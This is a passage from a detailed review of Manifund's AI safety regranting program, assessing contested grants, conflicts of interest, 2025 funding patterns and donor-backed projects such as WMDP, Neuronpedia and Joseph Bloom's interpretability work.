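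The secrecy bothered Richardson because a public proposal is supposed to help other funders find a project, and they can't assess a project they can't read about. Manifund normally sends people with confidential projects to other funders, but it made an exception for Epoch. On a later page about the program, where it promises to publish all grant information, Manifund shows part of Aschenbrenner's case for Epoch as a sample of its regrantors' thinking.

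Richardson also pointed out that Epoch already had major funders. According to Epoch AI's *Support us*, Open Philanthropy had given it about $13.2 million by the end of 2024. In the same month as the regrant, Jaan Tallinn gave it $600,000 for general support and another donor gave $400,000. Open Philanthropy added $8.5 million that April. Aschenbrenner knew Epoch had other money but said none of it was for this project. Richardson wondered whether that meant Epoch's leaders and funders considered the benchmark less valuable than its other work. They may have committed their money to other things, but an organisation with this much general support could probably have paid for a pilot within a few months.

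His most serious worry was that the benchmark would speed up AI progress. Companies now train models to reason by rewarding correct answers to problems, so they need many hard problems with answers that a computer can check. People who build benchmarks write such problems. OpenAI had commissioned Epoch's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and had sole access to all of it except a set that Epoch held back. Richardson suspected that OpenAI had expected some research or marketing benefit. He thought faster progress made a global catastrophe more likely, but acknowledged that many people disagree.

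Epoch accepts that many of its projects may advance AI, and describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good. It chooses projects because they help the public understand where AI is heading. The trade-off is particularly hard to avoid with Aschenbrenner's grant, because a test that accurately measures whether AI can automate AI research is useful both to forecasters and to companies trying to build such an AI. Whether it helps forecasters or companies more depends on who can use the questions and whether they can train on them. Richardson couldn't find this out because the plan was confidential.

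Nearly two years later, the result is still unclear. Epoch lists Aschenbrenner's grant only as funding for a pilot of a new benchmark. Its review of 2025, Epoch AI (2026), describes a harder tier of FrontierMath, which OpenAI commissioned, and two benchmarks then in development. One uses unsolved mathematical problems, and Schmidt Sciences paid for its pilot. The other tests long software projects, and the evaluation group METR funded it. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) announced another benchmark, which uses a complicated board game to test whether AI can learn from experience. Any of Epoch's later benchmarks might have drawn on the pilot that Aschenbrenner funded, but Epoch credits none of them to it. The pilot may also have failed, a risk that Aschenbrenner mentioned when he made the grant.

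### AI Frontiers and the rules on funding your own project

Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a magazine published by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. The magazine's staff wanted to publish expert articles on AI that were more careful than social media posts and quicker than academic papers, with the legal affairs site Lawfare as a model. Manifund's *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety* uses the project's original name, AI Safety & Society. The money was for writers, an editor, a project manager and marketing.

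Richardson was impressed by the first two weeks of articles and trusted the team, but he objected to funding the work from a regranting budget. Someone who admires the Center for AI Safety can donate to it directly, whereas someone who gives to Hendrycks's regranting budget is relying on him to find good work by other people. Richardson had no complaint about this single grant as a use of money, but he would have been less keen on the whole program if regrantors had mainly used their budgets this way.

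Manifund's rules allowed the grant. In what is probably the older version, Manifund lets regrantors give to their own projects and promises to examine those grants more closely before paying. In the later version, it allows such grants only "in certain circumstances", sets a stricter bar for them, and generally doesn't let regrantors pay their own salaries. It doesn't explain what the circumstances are or how the stricter bar works. The salary rule doesn't cover the whole conflict of interest, because regrantors can still pay their colleagues and raise the profile of organisations they run.

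Manifund also asks regrantors to disclose any romantic, professional, financial, housemate or family ties to the recipient, and some answer in much more detail than others. When Gleave gave Timaeus $50,000 in 2024, he wrote on Manifund that he advised the group about once a month but had no authority over it. He also disclosed that its founder worked in an office run by Gleave's non-profit, which might earn a little more if Timaeus grew.

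Hendrycks's entire disclosure for AI Frontiers was "I will be advising this project." The proposal lists him first among the team, so he wasn't hiding the connection, but he became editor-in-chief, and the disclosure understates his involvement. A regrantor in this position can instead pass the project to another regrantor, as Joel Becker did with Miti Saksena's biosecurity research.

AI Frontiers is still publishing. Its *All Articles* page lists 25 pieces between 19 June and 19 November 2026, slightly more than one a week, on subjects including nuclear deterrence, insurance against AI disasters and whether US states should ban legal personhood for AI. Hendrycks had worried that it would be hard to sustain a high rate of good contributions, and the magazine has at least sustained the rate. He also publishes his own views there, including a reply to critics of a deterrence strategy he supports.

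Richardson had said that if AI Frontiers turned out to have a big impact, he might care less about how it was funded. A steady supply of articles doesn't show that anyone has changed their mind or their policy. It's also hard to know whether the regrant made the magazine possible, because the Center for AI Safety, which funds it now according to AI Frontiers' *Dan Hendrycks*, might have paid for its launch too.

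### Was WMDP a fairer test?

Hendrycks disputed his place in the review because AI Frontiers was only a couple of weeks old. He thought Richardson should have looked at his $190,000 grant for the WMDP benchmark, which was similar but had had more time to produce results.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions that measures whether an AI model has knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity that could help someone cause serious harm. The questions cover background knowledge that such a person would need but leave out the dangerous details, so researchers can share the test openly. A high score shows that a model knows the background, but not that it could guide someone through an attack.

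The research leads were Alex Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Nat Li, a third-year undergraduate there. They had asked for $280,000. In Manifund's *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs*, Rachel Weinberg apologised for having to cut this to $190,000 because the regrantors' pot had no more money. Hendrycks disclosed that he would advise this project too.

The Center for AI Safety built the benchmark with the data company Scale AI, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #32*. The resulting paper has more than 50 listed authors and appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, according to Li. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the published version has 3,668.

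The researchers also wanted to reduce the danger they were measuring, so they worked on unlearning, which means altering a trained model to remove some chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. A successful method should lower a model's WMDP score to about the level of guessing without making the model worse at ordinary biology or programming. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced an unlearning method called CUT alongside the questions.

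Other researchers have since used WMDP to test unlearning methods, partly to show their shortcomings. In the comments on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, someone who had worked on WMDP was glad to see it used as intended and thought people had been too confident in existing methods. A model can stop giving the right answers while its weights still hold the information, which someone might be able to recover. WMDP scores alone can't rule this out, so researchers also need to test whether the knowledge can be recovered.

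Hendrycks was right that two weeks was too soon to judge AI Frontiers by its results. WMDP is good evidence that a regrantor can fund a project connected to their own organisation and get something useful for the whole field. But Richardson objected that donors could have supported Hendrycks's organisation directly, and they could have funded WMDP that way too. Hendrycks also chose WMDP as his example after he knew it had worked.

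The WMDP grant does fit Manifund's standard better in other ways. It paid for two young researchers' consultants. The timing also mattered, because an executive order had recently directed NIST, the US standards agency, to help develop standards for powerful AI models, and Hendrycks thought research then had a much better chance of influencing them.

The six successes that Manifund advertised in 2026 include WMDP but none of the three grants that Richardson doubted. Manifund chose the six by asking an AI system, Claude Cowork, to rank its past regrants in hindsight, then using those ranked first to fifth and eighth. Their absence from the list is only weak evidence against the three doubted grants, because they were made a year or more later than most of the successes, and one funded a project that nobody outside could assess.

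### SaferAI

SaferAI rates how well the leading AI companies manage the risks of their models, and helps write the technical standards that accompany laws such as the EU's AI Act. Gleave gave it $100,000 in February 2025. The group said it would spend its next $300,000 on hiring machine learning researchers and research assistants, giving its part-time senior staff more work, and paying its executive director, Siméon Campos, who had been living on other grants.

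Richardson worried that SaferAI was growing too fast for its leaders to manage. Much of the team was junior, including Campos, and the more experienced members had mostly worked in other fields, such as aviation standards and labour policy. More money achieves less at an organisation that also lacks management than at one that lacks only money. Richardson thought paying Campos's salary was a more straightforwardly good use of the grant than hiring more junior staff.

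Gleave knew about these problems when he made the grant. He wrote on Manifund that rapid growth and an inexperienced leadership team were likely to strain SaferAI, and that it was running many different kinds of project at once. SaferAI planned to narrow its focus over the next six months. Gleave still judged it worth funding, so he and Richardson disagreed mainly about how much the problems mattered.

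Gleave stood by the grant when Manifund asked about it. He said that SaferAI couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money, which severely limited its other funding options, and that it was one of very few policy groups to have had any influence in the EU. It was the only one he could think of in France, though France has another group with official contacts. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, describes close links with the national laboratory that was preparing to set up the country's AI evaluation body, and has presented AI risks to several regulators.

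His point about Open Philanthropy is stronger. If the field's largest funder can't support a group, a regrant to that group is less likely to save the funder money. Manifund's guidance makes an exception for such cases, at least where Open Philanthropy's reputation is the obstacle. But SaferAI had several other funders and couldn't publish the full list, so donors couldn't tell how badly it needed Gleave's $100,000.

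The grant wasn't local in Manifund's sense. Gleave knew Campos only from chats at conferences about twice a year, and he admitted he hadn't searched widely for alternatives. He claimed only that SaferAI cleared his bar for this kind of work, not that it was the best available use of the money. Yet it was by far his largest regrant, as his earlier ones ranged from $1,500 to $50,000. He described it as about a quarter of his total Manifund budget, which would be right for the $400,000 he received in 2023, but Manifund had taken most of that back. The grant was 44% of the $225,000 he had received since, and it used up most of what he had left.

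SaferAI reported in one line that it spent the grant on general support and on hiring two machine learning researchers. Campos was still running the organisation in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Siméon CAMPOS* (2025), but the OECD profile *Siméon Campos* now lists him as founder and board member. The OECD's profile of the managing director, *Henry Papadatos*, credits him with creating the company ratings, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio backs. In 2026 Papadatos and two colleagues, James Gealy and Malcolm Murray, co-wrote *Open problems in frontier AI risk management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a University of Oxford paper with 29 authors.

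SaferAI's people remained active in the field, and the growth that worried Richardson doesn't seem to have stopped them. But most of their best-known work, including the ratings, was under way before the grant. The grant most clearly paid for the two researchers.

### Chen's four warning signs

Chen saw a pattern in the three grants. Each was large, at $100,000 or more, went to an established organisation that already had plenty of money, and came from a single regrantor who was extraordinarily busy.

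These signs probably have a common cause. Finding ten unknown researchers and checking their plans takes much more time than making one big grant to a group with a good reputation, so a busy person with an unspent budget will tend to choose the big grant. Gleave's decision to put most of his remaining money into SaferAI without a wide search fits this explanation, as do the late recommendations that D's regrantors sent Manifund at the end of 2023.

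But Chen didn't want to turn the signs into rules. Sometimes a regrantor should spend their whole budget on one grant, and his defence of giving more to proven groups such as Apollo applied here too. Most regrants come from one person anyway, so that sign would apply to most of the program. Busy people are usually busy because they are competent and well connected. Their names also help Manifund raise money and look legitimate, though Chen didn't want to give that too much weight. He found it "really hard to say" how much the pattern mattered.

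Past grants support his caution. In 2023, Aschenbrenner gave Ethan Perez's collaborators $400,000 for computing. That grant shows much the same pattern, and it contributed to several published papers. WMDP, funded by one busy regrantor, cost nearly $200,000 and became widely used. The signs are therefore a poor guide to whether a project will succeed. They are more useful for guessing whether it would have found the money elsewhere, which Manifund needs to know when deciding whether to keep running the program.

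Manifund responded mainly by recruiting more regrantors from more fields for 2025 and giving each of them less money. None of the three regrantors behind the doubted grants was among the twelve who gave substantial sums in the next cycle. Manifund is still interested in busy people, though. Its 2026 list of people it would like to recruit as regrantors includes Aschenbrenner, now listed as an investor and the founder of Situational Awareness.

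## What the 2025 regrantors paid for

Manifund's next regranting cycle ran from April 2025 to June 2026, and twelve regrantors did nearly all the giving. Manifund lists 146 grants to 88 projects, totaling about $1.98 million from a budget of $2.1 million. The average grant was about $13,600, but the median was $6,250, because ten grants of $50,000 or more made up 43% of the money. The 110 grants of $10,000 or less made up 27%.

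Regrantors also tended to back the same projects. The three largest projects received a third of the money and the eight largest received 56%:

| Project | What it does | Regrants | Largest giver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Research on the transition to superintelligent AI | $365,000 | Neel Nanda, $200,000 |
| Lyptus Research | Tests of AI models' hacking abilities | $150,000 | Joel Becker, all of it |
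| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs the forum LessWrong and the conference venue Lighthaven | $135,000 | Alexandra Bates and Lauren Mangla, $50,000 each |
| Apart Research | Weekend research events and fellowships | $115,000 | Richard Ngo, $100,000 |
| Film on gradual disempowerment | Script and plans for a feature film | $100,000 | Gavin Leech, $97,000 |
| AI Digest | Interactive explainers and demonstrations of AI | $97,000 | Joel Becker, $72,000 |
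| Acausal research and interventions | Research on how AI systems might cooperate without contact | $80,000 | Thomas Larsen, $40,000 |
| Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship | Support for new writers on AI | $70,000 | Neel Nanda, $60,000 |

### Where the money went

Almost half of the money went to organisations for their general running costs:

| Purpose | Projects | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
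| General support for organisations working on AI | 13 | $900,000 |
| Specific research projects and research software | 33 | $495,000 |
| Media and outreach | 10 | $340,000 |
| Career support, travel and events | 14 | $110,000 |
| Work outside AI safety | 17 | $85,000 |
| Philanthropic advising | 1 | $50,000 |

Forethought and Lyptus do research, but their grants count as general support here because the regrantors were funding a whole group rather than one study. Counting them as research would raise that category to about $1 million, just over half of the total. AI Digest and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism count as media. CaML, which works on making AI systems care about animals, counts as AI research, while animal welfare projects with no connection to AI count as outside the field. Some of the smallest grants could go in a different row, but moving them would hardly change the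 totals.

Manifund has no official restrictions on causes, so its AI safety program also paid for a YouTube channel on progress studies ($20,000), videos about free speech in Britain ($8,000) and a project to improve eligibility for organ donation ($5,000). Austin Chen made most of the grants outside AI safety, including one of $400 towards ending the culling of male chicks.

### Forethought: five regrantors and an established group

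Forethought is a non-profit led by Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Max Dalton. It studies problems that superintelligent AI could cause even if researchers solve alignment, such as a small group using AI to stage a coup. In its Manifund proposal, Forethought planned to hire at least three more researchers, with the exact number depending partly on funding. It also wanted to pay for fellowships, events and follow-up work with policymakers. In a separate appeal, the head of Forethought warned that it might soon lack the money to hire everyone it wanted.

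Nanda asked Forethought to apply and then gave it $200,000, the largest grant of the cycle. He valued its high-level thinking about strategy. Ethan Perez, who gave $100,000, wrote on Manifund that Forethought had been one of the biggest influences on his own safety research and had raised areas that he and some collaborators hadn't considered. Bates gave $50,000, explaining on Manifund that she thought Forethought was at least somewhat short of money and would do more work with extra donations. Mangla and Ryan Kidd gave a combined $15,000.

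None of the regrantors who funded Forethought had discovered it. It had raised $5.2 million in the previous twelve months, more than five times Manifund's funding cutoff for a small group, and Longview and Coefficient Giving had both evaluated it and recommended it to donors. The five regrants totalled $365,000, or 7% of what Forethought had just raised. If its researchers cost about as much as Apollo's did in 2023, that would pay for roughly two of them for a year.

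Local knowledge, the usual argument for regranting, seems to have played little part in most of these choices. Perez did have relevant knowledge, because he could tell whether Forethought's ideas were useful to someone doing safety research at an AI company. Nanda's grant looks more like the large grants by busy people that Chen had noticed earlier. Judging by the ledger on his Manifund page, Nanda had about $298,000 unspent before the grant. To give away $200,000 in $5,000 grants, he would have had to assess forty projects.

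According to Manifund, Forethought has since taken on at least one visiting scholar, former LTFF manager Linchuan Zhang. Forethought's proposal had named a visiting fellows program as one possible use of extra money, though with a budget of this size it could have paid for one without that money.

### Lyptus Research: from a career change to a research group

Becker began supporting Lyptus in September 2025 with $32,000 for Sean Peters, an Australian with twelve years' experience as a software engineer and team lead who wanted to move into AI safety. A further $41,000 paid for research on how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. Lyptus Research's *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia* describes the results of the $73,000 in funding.

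Peters and Jack Payne, who had graduated in 2025, adapted a method from METR, where Becker worked. METR estimates the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Lyptus applied this method to hacking, and ten security professionals helped establish how long the tasks take people. It published the results in April 2026 but shelved the other half of the planned research.

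By then the group had overspent, and Peters had put in some of his own money. He asked for $100,000 to keep three people working for two months while Lyptus registered as a charity and prepared larger applications. The sum included $20,000 in back pay for him.

Becker relied heavily on his colleagues' assessment, especially Nate Rush's. He found the research careful and modest in its claims, and thought it compared favourably with similar work by the UK AI Security Institute. He mainly worried that the newest models would probably solve all the tasks, so the test could no longer measure differences between them. He urged Lyptus to create much harder tasks and use more AI to do the work, although after another talk with Rush he was less sure that the harder tasks had to be about hacking.

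Becker also thought Peters was asking for too little. He wasn't yet comfortable recommending $500,000, but he wanted the conversation to start there because repeated fundraising was wasting both their time. Peters replied with two possible six-month budgets, $300,000 and $600,000. The larger one would let Lyptus try something ambitious, comparing professional hackers with AI agents as they attack real companies that have agreed to take part. Two professional hackers cost around $30,000 a week.

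Becker gave the $100,000 and then his last $50,000, which together covered half of the smaller budget, and he approached other funders. With his own budget larger than in 2023, he came close to starting an organisation, but he ran out of money just as the group was ready to grow.

Including the two grants to Peters, Becker put $223,000 into this work, nearly two-thirds of what he gave in the cycle. Few other funders could have judged the work as well as he could, because it extended his employer's method. That connection may also have made him value it more than an outsider would. But he started with a small grant and could read the results before making a large one, and Chen considered this an example of regranting at its best.

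### Apart Research: a rescue

Apart Research runs weekend events where people try out AI safety research, and helps the most promising participants turn their ideas into papers. Apart Research (2025) reported 42 events with more than 3,500 participants, 22 peer-reviewed publications, and only enough money to last until June 2025. It wanted $954,800 for another year. It calculated that $238,700 would fund its research and events for three months, and that $120,000 would keep the organisation open but require cuts to its staff and all its programs.

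With three weeks to go, the appeal had raised only $346 on Manifund, from ten people. In *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a past participant who had donated about $300 asked why such an established group had no reserves. Apart replied that it had been confident of getting another grant from the LTFF after doing better than promised with the last one. According to Apart, the LTFF manager handling its application ranked it second among all those they were assessing, but the fund was short of money and turned Apart down because of the size of the request. Open Philanthropy had also given less than Apart hoped.

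The participant had noticed that regrantors often gave $1,000 to $2,000 to campaigns like this one. Ngo gave $100,000 and explained why publicly in one sentence, writing that a culture of hands-on experimentation was probably the best form of outreach for AI safety and that Apart had built one well. Kidd gave $10,000 and Leech about $5,000. Leech liked Apart's results and its openness to newcomers, and noted that several similar groups also struggled to get money from institutions. He wondered whether the target of nearly $1 million put people off by making their donations look small.

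Apart raised $135,000 on Manifund, just above the level at which it expected to survive with severe cuts, though it was also collecting donations on its own website. It reorganised during the campaign. Apart told Chen on Manifund that its co-founder Esben Kran had become chairman and interim chief executive, with the main task of finding a permanent replacement. Kran was also building Seldon, a related for-profit company. Apart planned more frequent events and a new workshop every quarter.

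Apart was two and a half years old and had raised about $680,000 in the previous year, so Ngo's $100,000 was not really seed money. But Apart needed the money within weeks, and it said that a funder that wanted to help could not afford to. Ngo's grant therefore probably made more difference to Apart than Nanda's $200,000 did to Forethought, though Ngo wrote very little about why he gave it.

### A film about gradual disempowerment

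Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose control of their future without any sudden AI takeover, by handing more and more of the economy, politics and culture to AI systems. Petr Salaba, a director who had made AI-assisted videos for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, proposed a feature film on the subject in *Development of a Cautionary Tale Feature Film about Gradual Disempowerment*. The film might mix documentary with AI-generated drama. Raymond Douglas, one of the researchers behind the idea, would co-write the script, and another, Jan Kulveit, would advise.

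The $100,000 paid only for development, which meant a draft script, test footage, and plans for production, publicity and fundraising. Salaba estimated that making the film would cost another $2 million, and that promoting and distributing it would cost $3 million to $5 million. He thought that with generative AI, $2 million could cover production that would normally cost about $40 million.

Leech disclosed that he had worked with Salaba on the podcast, and confirmed that Salaba's methods cut costs by more than a factor of ten. He trusted Salaba not to make the film manipulative and admired his AI art, though he rarely admired other people's. He worried mainly about distribution, because Salaba had only one lead and negotiations with lawyers could delay everything. He also worried that someone else might get to the theme first. Leech gave $85,000, apparently everything left in his budget,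 and later added $12,480 so the project would reach its funding minimum.

Chen gave just $2,500. He liked the idea of reaching people who watch videos but don't read essays, but $2 million seemed expensive to him, and this grant would produce only a demo. He also said Patel's ordinary interviews seemed more popular than the AI-generated documentaries. When he asked what would happen to any profits, Salaba said they would probably go back to funders or pay for more educational films, and promised to settle the details during development.

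Salaba planned to finish development by the end of 2025 and release the film in the third quarter of 2026. By early 2026 he had posted no progress report on the project's Manifund page. The regrant will have achieved very little unless someone provides at least twenty times as much for production. The regrantor spent well over half of his money for the cycle on it, which is a big gamble even by the standards of hits-based giving.

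### How the regrantors differed

The twelve regrantors gave in very different ways:

| Regrantor | Grants | Total | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | 22 | $448,000 | $200,000 |
| Joel Becker | 11 | $350,000 | $100,000 |
| Ryan Kidd | 38 | $214,000 | $20,000 |
| Gavin Leech | 9 | $168,000 | $85,000 |
| Richard Ngo | 3 | $120,000 | $100,000 |
| Ethan Perez | 2 | $110,000 | $100,000 |
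| Alexandra Bates | 2 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Thomas Larsen | 5 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Lauren Mangla | 4 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Marcus Abramovitch | 7 | $95,000 | $24,000 |
| Austin Chen | 30 | $92,000 | $10,000 |
| Marius Hobbhahn | 10 | $83,000 | $25,000 |

Kidd's median grant was $5,000. His Manifund page lists $502 for a researcher to travel from China to a conference, $600 for someone to present a poster in Tokyo, $5,000 for travel to New Zealand's first AI safety conference, and $6,500 for an AI safety musical. Some of these fit his stated interest in building up AI safety outside San Francisco and London. He also added small sums to projects that others were funding, including $5,000 to Forethought, about a thousandth of what Forethought had raised that year.

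Becker's eleven grants went to at most four recipients, because he kept funding people whose work he liked. His Manifund page lists four payments to AI Digest in about six months, rising from $10,000 or $20,000 to $31,700. AI Digest runs the Agent Village, where AI agents attempt open-ended tasks in public. Becker wanted more tests of this kind because ordinary benchmarks include only tasks that a computer can score.

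Larsen was the most willing to back research that would probably fail. He gave $40,000 to an independent alignment researcher known as Thane, although he thought the research would most likely not matter. He explained on Manifund that he funded it because it was cheap, few people were trying anything similar, and he expected most grantmakers to find it hard to assess. He gave another $40,000 to the acausal research team, which studies how AI systems that can never communicate might still cooperate by predicting each other's choices. He thought the team might well make no progress, and that even progress might do harm, but he had asked several people he trusted and all of them recommended it. Chi Nguyen, who ran the project, later wrote that its funding and organisation had changed a lot and still weren't settled.

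Abramovitch said he preferred unusual practical projects, writing on his profile that he would rather fund a group building refuges on islands than someone doing research on a laptop for a year. None of his grants in this cycle went to island refuges, and the largest, $24,110, went to research on isolating knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons inside language models.

### Small grants, but often to established groups

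When Manifund announced the 2025 regrantors, it described regrants as a way to seed early-stage projects with $5,000 to $50,000. About 85 of the 146 grants were within that range, about 55 were smaller, and six were larger. Those six accounted for a third of the money.

The cycle was further from the plan than it looks from grant sizes alone. Bates's and Mangla's $50,000 grants to Lightcone were within the range, but Lightcone already ran LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and a conference venue. The money for Lyptus exceeded the range but went to a very young group. Forethought and Lightcone together received $500,000, a quarter of the total. The share rises to about 40% with Apart, AI Digest, Transluce, Tarbell and the research fellowship program PIBBSS, which all had track records already.

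The regrantors who funded Lightcone mostly argued that the usual funders wouldn't support it. Larsen wrote that it couldn't get money from many of them, and Mangla wrote that it tended to have a harder time with them. Mangla wasn't very worried that LessWrong would close without her donation. She wanted Lightcone to have enough money to experiment, for example with new programs and events, and to build websites for other projects.

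Hobbhahn gave $25,000, about half of what he had left, although he had intended his budget for individuals studying whether AI models scheme. Researchers he mentored at MATS liked working at Lighthaven, and he thought it was a great venue. He also thought institutions should be funding it, because it needs large sums and raising them through many small donations creates a lot of extra work.

Gleave had defended his SaferAI grant in a similar way. Forethought's supporters could not make that argument, since Coefficient Giving was recommending Forethought to donors. But the people vouching for Lightcone were also close to it. Mangla and Larsen both worked at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027* and had a working relationship with Lightcone. Both disclosed this, and Mangla admitted that working with Lightcone had probably influenced her decision. The AI Futures Project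 itself received $15,000 from Chen, Nanda and Kidd in the same cycle.

Leech's $10,000 grant to a philosopher named Peli was much closer to what Manifund had in mind. Peli wanted to train AI models using ideas from virtue ethics, and the usual funders had turned him down. Leech suspected that the proposal put them off because it had almost no technical detail, and that they didn't know Peli was a competent experimenter. Leech knew this from working with him on two machine learning papers. He expected Peli to have trouble getting other researchers to read the results, and hoped that having his own funding would help Peli find a collaborator.

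## Neuronpedia, Joseph Bloom and the projects that individual donors helped to fund

Peli got his grant because Leech had worked with him. People who don't know a regrantor can still post a proposal through Manifund's open call. Manifund started the call in 2023 to find more projects for its regrantors, and was surprised when people it had never dealt with began funding some of the projects too.

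### How strangers ask and give

An applicant describes the project on a public form and sets a minimum amount, a full funding goal and a deadline. The applicant then signs a grant agreement on the project's page. Manifund accepts any public-benefit project that a US charity may legally fund. It pays out only if donors together offer at least the minimum before the deadline.

A donor opens an account with an email address or Google login and adds money to a balance. Donors use a credit card for small sums and a bank transfer, donor-advised fund or cryptocurrency for larger ones. The donor then offers some of the balance to a project, and the offer stays pending until the project becomes active.

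In 2024, two people who wanted to help a Filipino effective altruism group were put off by having to pay into a Manifund account before they could pledge. In the comments on *EA Philippines needs your help*, one pointed out that Kickstarter charges backers only if a project goes ahead. The other assumed that Manifund could not refund the money if the project failed, and didn't know whether the site would have anything else worth funding. Austin Chen offered in principle to forward such money to another charity, but in practice only for larger sums, because of the paperwork. He also said he would consider letting people pledge before they paid.

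The minimum protects donors less than it seems to, because applicants choose it. EA Philippines wrote that it needed at least $28,000 to operate for a year, but it set its minimum at $500. Manifund would therefore send the group a $500 donation even if it raised nothing else. Donors were unlikely to need a refund, but they risked paying for a small part of a plan that nobody else supported.

### About forty donors in 2023

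The open call drew 150 proposals in 2023. About forty individuals gave $95,000 that year, just under 5% of the $2.01 million that Manifund paid out in grants, and a few of them gave most of it. Manifund thanked its ten largest individual donors, whose listed gifts add up to $100,740, more than the $95,000 reported for all forty. The list probably includes some of the $40,000 that outside investors put into impact certificates that year. The largest gift to a project was $25,000, and individuals gave almost nothing to regrantors' budgets.

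In late November 2026, Manifund counted $18 million paid to 520 projects, including $5.64 million through regrantors. The remaining $12.4 million is an upper limit on what individuals gave, because it includes money from large funders that Manifund's totals don't separate out.

AI Safety Camp, a training program, had raised $56,000 on Manifund by early 2024, and in the winter of 2025–26 SFF was matching individual gifts to it. But in the 2025 regranting cycle, other donors added little to some of the regrantors' favourite projects. AI Digest got $97,000 from regrantors and about $1,000 from everyone else, according to Manifund. Apart Research raised $135,000 on the site, $115,000 of it from regrantors.

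### Neuronpedia

In mid-2023 Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, sought money for Neuronpedia, an online game about the inside of a language model. Each neuron, or basic unit, in a model becomes active in response to certain text. Players looked at text that activated one neuron in GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, and suggested what the neuron was responding to. The software scored each suggestion by how well another model could use it to predict the neuron's activity. GPT-4 had already written explanations for these neurons, but they weren't very good, and Lin hoped people could do better.

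Chen gave Lin $2,500 that July, the first money Neuronpedia had received. The grant paid for a working version Lin had already built, which Chen thought would normally cost $10,000 to $20,000. Chen felt able to judge websites and was impressed by Lin's record of making apps. He was much less sure that the game would help AI safety, and asked regrantors with technical knowledge to comment.

Anton Makiievskyi, an individual donor, liked the game so much that he asked for a subscription, but he couldn't see how naming neurons would make AI safer. He also asked why the network couldn't explain itself. Lin replied that lessons from small models might carry over to larger ones. He admitted he was no expert and said Neuronpedia would probably have to move beyond single neurons.

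Makiievskyi's doubts were well founded. Players produced some of the roughly 20,000 explanations on the site, but around the start of 2024 Lin dropped the game and turned Neuronpedia into a research tool for sparse autoencoders. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the model's activity using a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as words beginning with M or phrases associated with northern England and Scotland. Neuronpedia gave each feature its own page, where researchers could see which text activated it, try new sentences and read an AI-written explanation.

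In his Manifund funding request, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Lin reported that by 9 February 2024 he had spent all his grants, including $25,000 from another funder, and was paying the bills himself. He was working more than 70 hours a week. He asked for $250,000 for a year, of which $90,000 would go to taxes, and said $500,000 would be ideal.

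The LTFF stepped in with funding, and other funders followed, including SFF and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants. Manifund says DeepMind and Anthropic now use Neuronpedia's software. Chen considers the $2,500 one of his most prescient grants, and he was right about Lin's ability. But Lin had built the game before Chen paid him and later abandoned it, so the money can't have contributed much to the research tool. Encouragement may have mattered more, since Lin still thanked Manifund as his first donor when he closed the page.

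In a later pitch to donors, Manifund says the proposal "got the attention of regrantors". Chen, who was running the site, was the only regrantor who funded it.

### Joseph Bloom

Many of the features on Neuronpedia came from Joseph Bloom, whom two other Manifund donors were supporting. Lin and Bloom together put about 295,000 features online. Bloom, a former data scientist, had worked independently on AI safety for six months before his Manifund grant. He helped maintain TransformerLens, a popular software package for studying language models, and Neel Nanda recommended him highly.

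Bloom's ledger shows eight gifts totalling $51,400. Marcus Abramovitch gave $25,000 from his regranting budget, and Dylan Mavrides, an individual donor, also gave $25,000. The other six gifts, one of them for $10, added $1,400.

Abramovitch gave Bloom about two and a half times as much as he gave Apollo, which is hard to reconcile with his preference for funding groups like Apollo before independent researchers. When asked on his proposal about working without a mentor, Bloom promised to look for one, but said a respected researcher thought he might be learning more alone than he would at an organisation. Nanda disagreed. Bloom added that DeepMind had recently interviewed him and turned him down, so the donors were not keeping him from a job there.

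Bloom began by studying small models that had learned to move around a simple grid, hoping to see how an AI system represents its goals. In a progress report on Manifund, he admitted that the work had gone more slowly than he expected, that his two published posts had attracted little interest, and that he couldn't claim to have advanced the field much. Other researchers had by then shown how useful sparse autoencoders were for language models. He asked Abramovitch and Mavrides whether he could switch to them, and both agreed.

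Bloom then wrote his own software for training sparse autoencoders and released a set of them for GPT-2 Small. Manifund credits the funding with helping him release the library SAELens and work with DeepMind on Gemma Scope, another interpretability project. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. Being allowed to change direction was probably as valuable as the money, because the original project was producing so little.

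Other funders deserve some of the credit. Bloom had a grant from Lightspeed for another six months, and he did much of the new work at MATS with Nanda as his mentor. Without Manifund, he could perhaps have started on the Lightspeed money and still been free to switch when the new technique appeared. With both grants, he had about a year of funding and time for a slow start. He also turned down funding from MATS because he didn't need it.

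By October 2024 Bloom was overseeing another researcher's project on Manifund. Chen recommended it to small donors because of Bloom's involvement, though he admitted he knew little about the research. The project had raised none of the $6,400 it needed.

### The *Shallow review*

Chen's recommendation appeared in Manifund's *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors*, alongside a proposal from Gavin Leech, who was not yet a regrantor. In 2023 Leech and a collaborator had summarised every active AI safety research project they could find. They had worked unpaid and failed to get a grant for it afterwards. Leech, in *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, offered donors three versions of an update:

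- $8,000 would pay for 80 hours of basic updating.
- $13,000 would pay for much more checking and analysis.
- $17,000 would add academic research and a polished report for policymakers.

Nanda paid for the $8,000 version. He thought the list was useful to newcomers, though he wasn't convinced that much had changed in a year. He expected the cheaper version to contain more mistakes, but thought readers would point out most of them in the comments.

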